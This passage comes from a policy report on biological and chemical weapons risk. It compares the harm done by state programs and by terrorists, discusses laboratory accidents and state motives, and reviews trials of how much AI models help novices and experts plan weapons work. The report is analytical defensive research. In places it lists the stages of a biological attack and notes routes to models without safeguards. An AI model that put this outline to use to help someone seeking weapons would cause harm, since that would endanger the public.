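- With only the years since 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, it is 4 in 52, or one every 13.
- With both exclusions, it is 3 in 47, or one every 16.

The choice of programs and years therefore changes how often state programs harm somebody by little more than a factor of two, but it changes the number of deaths far more. With Japan included, there are about 4,900 documented deaths, or 35 per program-year. The rate is 0.6 without Japan and Rhodesia, and 1.4 for the years since 1975. The four terrorist efforts killed five people, or 1.25 per attempt. Outside wartime, the biological records of states and terrorists are about the same.

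That result is fragile, partly because a year and an attempt are not equivalent units. The four terrorist efforts lasted perhaps nine years in total, so they harmed somebody every four or five years, more often than the states did. But analysts remember those four because they went further than most. Using the 33 biological attacks that Tin and colleagues found in the Global Terrorism Database instead lowers the average to about 0.3 deaths per attack.

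The six state programs are a biased sample too, since causing harm helps make a program famous. Carus's peak of eight active programs would allow at most 320 program-years between 1975 and 2015, and four events in 320 program-years is one every 80.

States lead again once chemical weapons are included. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, had counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war by early 2019 and attributed about 98% of them to the government. By that count, the Syrian government carried out nearly as many chemical attacks in one war as the 347 that DeLuca and colleagues found for terrorists worldwide over 48 years.

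### What the accidents imply

Sverdlovsk accounts for most of the confirmed biological deaths since 1945, and Carl Shulman, who writes about catastrophic risks, thinks accidents are the main lesson of the state programs. In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, he starts from the safety record of American government laboratories, where workers caught about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work. He applies that rate to the Soviet program, whose staff worked 200,000 to a million person-years over 20 years, depending on whether one counts 10,000 scientists or 50,000 employees. That implies 2,000 to 10,000 infections.

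Shulman probably overstates the number of people at risk. The Federation of American Scientists put the program's experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000, which would mean 200 to 400 infections. But he could still ask why none of a few hundred infections started a pandemic.

Shulman argues that the Soviet Union had hardly any germs capable of causing a pandemic. Of the more than 30 agents that its scientists reportedly studied, he judges that only smallpox and influenza could have kept spreading from person to person in the Soviet Union of the 1980s. A vaccine protected people against smallpox, and the influenza strains were much less deadly. Soviet scientists tried to make a smallpox virus that would defeat the vaccine, but failed. On his account, the limits of 1980s biology kept the world safe from a Soviet pandemic, and a program with the same aims and better tools would be far more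 dangerous.

He also cites simulations of a laboratory worker catching a new, transmissible strain of influenza. The main one gives a 10% to 20% chance that the infection escapes control and spreads widely, and others range from 5% to 60%. At one infection per 100 working years, the wider range implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic for each worker each year. A secret program with ten people handling such a virus would then have roughly a 5% to 45% chance of starting a pandemic within a decade. Anthropic estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is released, which is at the lower end of that range, but it expects most releases to be deliberate.

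Shulman, by contrast, expects deliberate use to be very rare, because a government that released a pandemic germ would be attacking its own population. His upper limit is the rate at which nuclear powers have used nuclear weapons, which is less than once in centuries of combined experience. Accidental releases from the Soviet program were at least ten times as frequent.

The weak point is the step from ordinary accidents to a pandemic. The infection rate is based on three infections in one set of American laboratories. Many of the Soviet accidents on Shulman's list come from Ken Alibek's memoir, which Shulman himself treats with caution. Other forecasters are less worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises a tournament that asked specialists and successful general forecasters about catastrophes, and reports that both groups expected fewer than one laboratory escape killing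 1,000 people by 2050. The forecasters also disagreed about base rates and which period of history to use, much as one would expect from the calculation above.

Accidents also happen outside weapons programs. Between 1963 and 1978, escapes from two accredited British laboratories caused at least 80 cases of smallpox and three deaths, while travellers brought in only four cases. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, most of them accidents in ordinary research. A weapons program makes this danger worse by seeking out germs that medicine can't stop and hiding its mistakes from outside doctors.

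### Objections to the comparison

Secrecy makes the comparison difficult. A government that hides a program also hides its victims, and Manheim and Lewis point out that a search of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 incidents. But secrecy also conceals harmless programs, which would lower the rate of harm per program-year if counted. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Terrorists' failures can also go unrecorded, as Aum's did for years. In a 2023 hearing cited by CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a former White House official said that classified records held "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state actors, so public counts may be too low for both states and terrorists.

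Critics can also say that the worst cases came from wars and tell us little about peacetime. Unit 731 had an occupied country to work in and a supply of prisoners whom nobody could protect. Its death toll therefore doesn't belong in an average meant to describe, say, a secret laboratory in a country at peace, but wartime cases still matter. Rhodesia, Iraq and Syria all used poison while fighting for survival, long after the Geneva Protocol, and governments will fight such wars again. Those three cases are most useful as evidence of the danger of chemical weapons in future wars.

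A more basic problem with historical averages is that a single event could cause more deaths than all earlier ones combined. Terrorists' biological attacks killed nine people in 50 years. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers without AI, about 10,000 times the historical rate, because the estimate includes rare epidemics that kill millions. An event with a 0.15% chance a year probably wouldn't happen in 50 years, so the historical average can't refute that estimate.

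The same reasoning applies to states. Manheim and Lewis classify the 1977 influenza pandemic as an accident that infected millions of people, though they can't say what kind of program it came from. Other researchers suspect a vaccine trial. If it did come from a weapons program, it would far exceed every other biological entry in the table. For extreme events, evidence about who could cause one is more useful than a death count, and on that evidence no other program compares with those of the two superpowers.

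Another objection is that an apocalyptic group like Aum might use a pandemic weapon that a state would only store. CNAS also judges that states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are hard to control. But stored weapons can still leak, and states have shown little restraint towards people who couldn't strike back, such as the Kurds of Halabja.

Finally, the historical record may be a poor guide to what people will do with capable AI systems, since none of the terrorists' failures or the states' successes involved one. If AI removes the shortage of skill that held back Aum, the four past cases will be of little use in predicting the next. Shulman's argument also depends on the future differing from the past, since he expects future scientists to succeed where Soviet ones failed. Some parts of the record should stay relevant for longer. Better software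 won't stop a tired technician from forgetting to replace a filter, and Rhodesia's poisoners didn't need advanced science.

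## Do states still want these weapons, and would they use them?

The United States says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, and several governments say that Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine. States therefore still appear to want both biological and chemical weapons. It is much less clear that any of them wants a weapon that could kill millions, the kind AI companies worry about most.

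### What the US government alleges

The US government reports each year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. In the latest report, from April 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) defines a biological weapons program as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. Its findings on four countries differ a good deal in strength.

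| Country | Finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive biological weapons program | Violation of the Biological Weapons Convention |
| North Korea | Has an offensive biological weapons program | Violation of the convention |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents and toxins for offensive purposes | Concern about compliance; no finding of a program |
| China | Has researched toxins for potential military purposes, and may not have eliminated an old program | Concern about compliance; no finding of a current program |

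The department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. It cites expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists worked on viruses as weapons. It dates North Korea's capability to the 1960s or earlier. Members of the convention are supposed to exchange information about their biological work every year, but North Korea has done so only once, in 1990, when it declared nothing.

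The other two findings, on Iran and China, are weaker than they may sound. The department believes Iran could use its legitimate health research to make lethal agents if its leaders asked, but doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to preserve that option. It says China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The department's concern about China now is mainly toxin research at military medical institutions, and that research could also have a peaceful purpose.

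In March 2026, US intelligence agencies took a harsher view of China, which they said probably has chemical or biological capabilities that threaten American forces. They also said North Korea is still pursuing pathogens that cause contagious diseases. They think most states with such programs have developed the weapons for small operations such as targeted killings, although some have expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thinks Russia is "probably expanding" what its chemical and biological programs can do, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments*.

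### How good the evidence is

All four governments deny having biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, China says that it complies with the convention and has never had an active program. Bugos and Masterson (2021) report in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* that the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the State Department's 2021 findings for lack of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists also wrote, in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, that the 2020 edition offered little evidence, though that article mainly concerned nuclear treaties.

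The complaint is partly fair. The State Department keeps its more detailed evidence classified, so outsiders can check very little beyond the building work at Sergiyev Posad, which is visible in commercial satellite images the Washington Post published in 2024. But a new high-security laboratory would be just as useful for defence. The case against Russia is still the strongest of the four, because Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a program, and Russia has never shown outsiders that its military laboratories stopped the work.

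Glenn Cross, the historian of Rhodesia's program, and Seth Carus are among the more sceptical specialists. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025), they start from the State Department's findings but stress how often intelligence services get this subject wrong. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological program and had almost no idea of the size of Japan's. Cross and Carus think intelligence services today would probably miss a small secret program, because the research looks like ordinary civilian science. A program that trains soldiers and fills weapons is easier to spot.

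Evidence of chemical weapons is often better, because laboratories can test the victims. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands accused Russia of poisoning Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in an Arctic penal colony two years earlier. Their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, in samples from his body. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said his government had no reason to question the finding (Reuters, *Rubio says US does not dispute Navalny poisoning assessment*, 2026). Russia denies killing him. The think tank FDD complains in *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) that Russia has faced no meaningful penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

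US intelligence agencies count thousands of Russian chemical attacks on troops in Ukraine since 2022. Most involved tear gas and similar irritants, which drive soldiers out of trenches. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids their use in war. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that Russian forces had also dropped chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

### Russia's accusations against laboratories in Ukraine

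Russia makes accusations of its own. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it alleged that the United States was paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories had received American money under a program that helps former Soviet republics secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks.

Russia called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members that September, but they reached no agreement. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Independent investigators have debunked the claims, according to the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction*. Cross and Carus judge that few people outside Russia and its allies believed them.

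The vote also shows that a better-founded complaint could fail, because Russia could veto another country's request for the council to investigate Sergiyev Posad.

### Why a government might want such weapons

Cross and Carus warn that in most cases nobody knows precisely why a government started its program. The better-documented cases suggest several motives, often in combination.

A weaker country may hope to deter a stronger one with biological weapons, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991 when he reserved biological missiles for use if his government was threatened. In Paxton's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane point out that a government might consider biological weapons cheaper and easier to get than nuclear ones. Cross and Carus doubt that biological weapons work as a substitute. A threat deters only an enemy who knows about it, and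 governments hide these programs. Only the United States and Egypt publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had it.

Rulers may also want these weapons because they fear their own people. Gregory Koblentz, an American political scientist, argued in 2013 that explanations of chemical and biological programs paid too much attention to foreign enemies and too little to regime security, meaning a government's wish to survive threats at home. His cases were Saddam's Iraq and apartheid South Africa. Cross and Carus make the related point that most of these programs since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services rather than armies.

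Intelligence services often want poisons for assassination, as the Soviet secret police did. A death that looks natural is easy to deny, and even an obvious poisoning may carry few consequences. After Kim Jong Un's half-brother was killed with the nerve agent VX in Malaysia in 2017, North Korea denied responsibility and prosecutors dropped the murder charges against the suspects. Assassins who used biological weapons have always chosen toxins, according to Cross and Carus, who know of only one case in which anyone considered an infectious germ. A government that collects poisons for assassination may therefore have no interest in starting epidemics.

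Some programs owed more to an ambitious scientist or official than to strategy. Ishii Shiro in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa both built organisations around themselves. Cross and Carus find that such advocates rarely had more than a vague idea of how their weapons would help in a war, and that the people running some programs began looking for a military purpose after the work had started. In Nazi Germany, the SS pursued offensive biological work even though Hitler had forbidden it. Institutions with budgets and staff can keep a program running long after its original purpose has disappeared.

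Finally, a government may want a program because it fears that a rival has one. Britain, Canada and the United States developed biological weapons in the Second World War so that they could retaliate against Germany, whose own effort turned out to be small. Cross and Carus think poor intelligence about Germany served more to justify the American program than to motivate it. But Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat official who later defected, said he had believed in a secret American program until he toured its supposed sites in December 1991. US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that adversaries probably keep their programs partly because they think the United States and its allies have such capabilities. If so, some Russian officials may sincerely believe part of what their government says about American laboratories.

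### Why most governments abstain

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programs since 1900. At most ten were active at any one time, in the late 1970s, slightly more than the peak in Carus's earlier survey. They count two now, including only programs that the State Department asserts exist. Cross and Carus call this an all-time low, which can't be quite right, since Carus had previously counted none for 1920. The number will also miss any small programs that escape detection. Even so, most governments that could make a biological weapon have apparently chosen not to.

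Cross and Carus think the main reason is that the weapons aren't very useful. Germs take time to make people ill, and a general can't predict how far they will spread. Japan is the only country that has used them on a large scale in war, and its attack on Zhejiang in 1942 sickened its own troops.

A contagious disease poses the greatest danger to the attacker's own population. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in Paxton's collection that germs engineered to cause pandemics are so hard to control that they have no value for attack or deterrence. Specialists disagree about how COVID-19 affected governments' interest in biological weapons. Cross and Carus expect it to have discouraged governments, because the disease went everywhere and nobody could direct its spread. Yassif, Korol and Kane worry that the damage may have made the weapons more attractive. Cross and Carus's view is more convincing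 for any government that cares about its own people or economy, but a government that expected to cope with a pandemic much better than its enemy might reach the opposite conclusion.

Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained Saddam in 1991. But retaliation depends on the victim knowing who attacked, and the European Leadership Network points out that biological attacks are harder to trace than nuclear ones. The threat of retaliation therefore deters open use in a war better than it deters a covert attack that looks like a natural outbreak.

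The treaty's role is more controversial. Michelle Bentley, another contributor to Paxton's collection, argues that people's revulsion towards biological weapons is real and that policymakers neglect this taboo. Cross and Carus reply that governments readily give up weapons they consider useless, particularly if signing a treaty improves their standing. They add that challenges to the norm have grown in recent years without a visible increase in the number of programs.

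Chemical weapons partly test these explanations. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but Syria and Russia have still used chemical weapons. That suggests a norm alone won't stop a government that sees an advantage in breaking it. Low military value isn't a reliable restraint either. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, Erath (2026) notes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, although they are generally thought to have little military use. Governments at war have used them against fighters in trenches and civilians without gas masks, against whom even a crude weapon was effective.

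### Disasters that nobody has to choose

In 2024, CNAS judged large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term. Cross and Carus go further, saying that releasing a lethal pathogen on a massive scale would serve nobody's interests, except perhaps those of an apocalyptic group. Both judgements fit the history since 1945, but they fit less well with Anthropic's view that most releases of a pandemic weapon would be deliberate.

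However, a weapons program can cause a disaster without anyone deciding to start a pandemic. Yassif, Korol and Kane accept that deliberately causing a global catastrophe would not serve most states' aims, but they warn that a highly transmissible agent could escape by accident, or that an attack meant for a limited target could spread much further than intended. Theft is also possible, given the source of the anthrax in the 2001 letters and the uncounted copies of Project Coast's files.

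Covert use is even more likely, because it gives a government deniability that an open attack would not. Cross and Carus think the realistic uses of biological weapons are assassination, sabotage, and attacks on an enemy's economy, including its crops and livestock. A state might combine such attacks with cyberattacks and disinformation while avoiding open war. Rhodesia carried out similar covert attacks with poison, though it did so during a war.

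Not every program poses all of these dangers. A laboratory that makes toxins for assassins can't start a pandemic by accident. The risk of a catastrophic accident depends on how many secret programs handle contagious pathogens, and there is very little public evidence about that. If the American claim that North Korea is still pursuing such pathogens is right, it matters more than most of the other allegations.

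### Could AI change what governments want?

If states abstain mainly because biological weapons are hard to control, more controllable ones could change their minds. According to CNAS, AI could in theory help an advanced state design weapons with more precise effects, perhaps limited to certain places or genetic groups. The state could then damage another country's food supply, or make much of its population ill, without putting its own people at the same risk. Inkstick's *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling* raises a similar concern, that biotechnology is wearing away the natural barriers to using these weapons.

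CNAS calls the more precise weapons speculative and says scientists may never overcome the technical obstacles. Weapons aimed at genetic groups look especially doubtful, because human populations overlap so much genetically that an attacker would probably endanger many of its own citizens. Crops are a more plausible target, since farmers often plant large areas with nearly identical varieties.

An attacker could also limit the damage at home with a vaccine that only it possessed. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but a government would still have to vaccinate tens of millions of people without revealing why, and the germ might evolve until the vaccine no longer worked. Vaccinating only soldiers and officials would be easier to hide, and might satisfy a ruler who cared little about everyone else. Faster vaccine design would also help the victims, so it could make an attack less rewarding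 as well as less risky for the attacker.

Cross and Carus object to the whole line of reasoning, which they call technological determinism. Whether leaders want these weapons depends on their enemies, their officials and their alternatives, as well as on what scientists can do. Biology has advanced enormously in recent decades, but the number of known state programs has not risen with it. This is good evidence that easier science does not by itself create demand. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those advances solved the problem of control that Cross and Carus consider important. They also concede that capabilities can shape intentions.

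The U.S. State Department says China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools in work related to biological weapons. This judgement about capability leaves open whether China wants to use them in this way.

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026, in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, that AI could also affect motives by making governments more afraid of one another. He reasons that leaders have to guess at a rival's intentions because biological research is dual-use. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

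Paxton then applies this to China and the United States. Prominent Americans, including Senator Ted Cruz and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to preserve their country's lead in AI and keep its benefits from China. Leading figures also say the technology has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat, whatever reassurances they receive, and become more suspicious of American biological research. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. An arms race could therefore begin even if AI had not yet made biological weapons any easier to build.

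Paxton describes what China might conclude, and Cross and Carus give reasons to doubt that such a conclusion would lead to an arms race. Past arms races involved weapons such as battleships and missiles, which rivals could see and count. Governments hide biological programs and often make the agents only when they need them, so a rival has nothing to match. Cross and Carus also note that Russia has spent about a decade accusing the United States and others of having biological weapons, and no country is known to have started a program in response.

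That example is less reassuring than it seems, because most governments thought Russia's accusations were false, whereas the American lead in AI is real and American politicians boast about it. Secrecy may prevent countries from matching each other weapon for weapon, but it also makes fears harder to dispel. A worried government might first expand its defensive research on dangerous pathogens, and its rival could easily mistake that for preparation for an attack.

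## Does AI help states more than lone actors?

AI could easily increase a lone actor's chance of making a biological weapon by a larger factor than a government's, because the lone actor's chance starts close to zero. Governments may still make more of the additional weapons that result from AI, since they start with a much better chance of success. The evidence comes from experiments with students, other novices and scientists with doctorates, most of whom only wrote plans. Weapons programs are secret, so nobody has run a controlled trial on one.

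### Three ways to measure the help

People who claim that AI helps one kind of attacker more than another may have any of three measures in mind:

- The ratio is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- The absolute increase is the number of extra successes, which depends on how many people try as well as on how much their chances improve.
- The added expected harm also depends on how often someone releases a finished weapon, deliberately or by accident, and on how many people then die.

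As a hypothetical example, suppose ten lone actors try to make a weapon while two governments run weapons programs.

| Invented example | Lone actors | State programs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.3% | 50% |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.25 |
| Extra successes | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Share of finished weapons released | 100% | 2% |
| Extra releases | 0.02 | 0.004 |

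AI triples the lone actors' chances of success and improves the governments' by only a quarter, but it adds ten times as many successes among governments as among lone actors. If governments keep nearly all their weapons in storage, however, lone actors account for five times as many extra releases as governments do. Governments would have to release 10% of their weapons for the two groups to account for equal numbers of extra releases.

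That break-even figure is sensitive to the other inputs. If a government's weapon killed ten times as many people as a lone actor's, the figure would fall to 1%. If a hundred lone actors tried instead of ten, it would rise to 100%, meaning governments would have to release every weapon they made. Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons, 5% to 20% per decade, includes the break-even figure of 10%, so it doesn't settle the question.

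A large increase in laboratory success may also mean a smaller increase in real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The difference is plausible because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some human-caused outbreaks are accidents that don't involve novices.

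### Do governments need the help?

Governments have less to gain from AI if they can already make the weapons they want. Al Mauroni, who writes about defence against unconventional weapons, raises this objection in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He thinks known agents such as anthrax and plague would meet a government's needs, and an unaltered germ might even be harder to trace to its maker. He therefore sees no reason for Russia, China, North Korea or Iran to seek an AI model's help with a novel weapon.

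Mauroni's objection is convincing for governments that want a poison for assassination or sabotage, as most of them apparently do. It fits the Soviet Union less well, since Soviet leaders had plenty of known agents and still told Biopreparat to create novel ones. He also assumes that a government would use AI mainly to design something new, but a government that could not get a known agent to work would want help with that too.

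Mauroni expects an angry loner to buy a rifle, and he does not conclude that lone actors are the greater worry. He doubts that AI would remove the hardest obstacles to a biological attack, citing a list of requirements that Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet program, published in 2005: an attacker has to obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it, store it while scaling up production, and disperse the product. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing a germ, but not much with obtaining the strain or dispersing it. If he is right, a lone actor with no strain and no means of spreading it still could not carry out an attack, whereas a government could often get both.

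The better argument for expecting lone actors to gain a lot from AI is that they have no colleagues. A government can hire the kind of bacteriologist that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but someone working alone may have only an AI system to ask.

### What novices have gained so far

Most tests of novices measure how well they plan. In Anthropic's two-day trial on acquiring a biological weapon, people using Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 63% on a detailed marking scheme, while people with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of 2.53 was just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, but the company applied them anyway. People using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the internet-only group.

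However, all the participants made critical mistakes, so the ratio of their scores does not show how much more often they would have succeeded. Scores could double even if every plan would still have failed to produce a weapon.

AI has helped novices considerably with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from Scale AI's research division, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology tasks, where people without it scored slightly higher.

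A larger study of planning found that AI helped much less. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts. Most had taken at least one relevant university course, but none had a degree in the subject. For the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend. Some wrote a plan with AI from the start, some wrote one without it, and some used AI only to revise a plan they had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

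The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all three conditions, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely. Biology showed the least uplift. The more sceptical of the two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The study is good evidence about the kind of attacker it modelled, but every participant had a lone actor's budget, so it can't show what a government would gain.

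*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of practical skill, which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use AI models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy.

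Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI did help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 stages monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

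The participants had a novice's training, but they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies on hand, which is closer to what a government could provide. A lone actor would have to acquire the laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, and would probably have a lower chance of success unless they were willing to practise for much longer than eight weeks.

The models in the trial are also old now. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. They could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks or days. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences or the wrong materials. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said four newer models with better biological skills had come out by the time his team published,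 and that they seemed to make such errors less often. A follow-up trial was due later that year.

Developers have kept releasing stronger models since he said that. Anthropic released one of them, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, in November 2026, and warns on the model's page that models of this class have enough knowledge of biology for someone to misuse them to make dangerous weapons. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do today.

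### What trained scientists gain

Novices may gain less than experts because they can't tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often failed to recognise a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. Participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programs, says more generally in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is wrong.

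In an early test of GPT-4, OpenAI gave planning tasks about biological threats to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the overall uplift was mild at most, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Anthropic has since tested much stronger models with experts. It asked people with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted the errors that would have made each protocol fail. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's tests, reports that people using Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of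 1.8 or more would rule out its more serious level of concern.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a defensive exercise with Mythos 5 in which participants tried to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates took part, each paired with someone skilled in using AI models. Three specialised in plant disease, two of them among the world's leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists.

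Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. The teams finished the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team used the model, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. The specialists did slightly better this time, although the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The specialists' advantage came from noticing technical problems that the model missed. More generally, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

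These exercises suggest that AI can partly replace a rare specialist if the user is already a competent scientist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. Many governments employ competent scientists but have no world-class weapons specialists. The rice exercise produced the strongest warning sign of all the tests behind Anthropic's concern that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers.

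The evidence is still thin. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* reports that possibly fewer than ten experts tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1, and only three of them worked on chemical weapons. Of those three, two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it zero out of four. As far as the reviewers could tell, nobody outside Anthropic checked the company's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons before it released the model.

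### Expert help is not the same as state help

Several writers treat expert uplift as the more urgent danger. Transformer reported that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is a late warning sign, because experts will get dangerous abilities from AI models first.

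Both views could be correct even if governments don't gain the most. Transformer's example of a sophisticated attacker is a disgruntled virologist, who would be a lone actor. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was also an expert acting alone. Evidence that AI helps experts is therefore a reason to worry about trained individuals as well as state programs.

A government could carry out much of the AI advice that a lone expert could not. In a trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic asked five teams of three people to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least help with acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. Those two stages are where a government's laboratories, suppliers and technicians matter most.

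Governments also have more ways to get a model without safeguards. Some can train their own, and anyone with suitable computers can adapt an open-weight model. A few could steal one. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, though it doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this.

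### The floor and the ceiling

AI may also make the worst possible weapon more destructive. In 2023 Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher then at the University of Oxford, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which predict how proteins or genes will behave or propose new ones. He argued that chatbots could make existing knowledge available to more people, which writers often call raising the floor, while design tools could raise the ceiling of harm by letting skilled people create pathogens worse than any seen before. On this view, chatbots would mainly help lone actors, and design tools governments and other capable organisations.

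The tools are hard for outsiders to use. A Transformer journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. But most design tools are free to download, and the division between them and chatbots is disappearing. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

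General-purpose models can already do some of this design work themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a problem in predicting and designing RNA sequences that 57 people, recruited from the top of the US job market in the field, had also attempted. The model's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of the human results, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

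Designs are also much more likely to work than they used to be. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, concludes that a small team can now make progress that would once have taken far more people and money.

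His example is a small biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry treatments into the brain. The work took months, and manufacturing and animal tests probably cost the most. A state could easily afford such a project, as could some university laboratories.

In March 2025 the National Academies judged that AI tools could help design toxins but could not yet modify or create pathogens, as Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge recounts. That judgement is now out of date, because researchers have grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, and Kaelber thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. He still doubts that AI can invent an entirely new virus, or that anyone could make one without access to the suppliers that ordinary biologists depend on.

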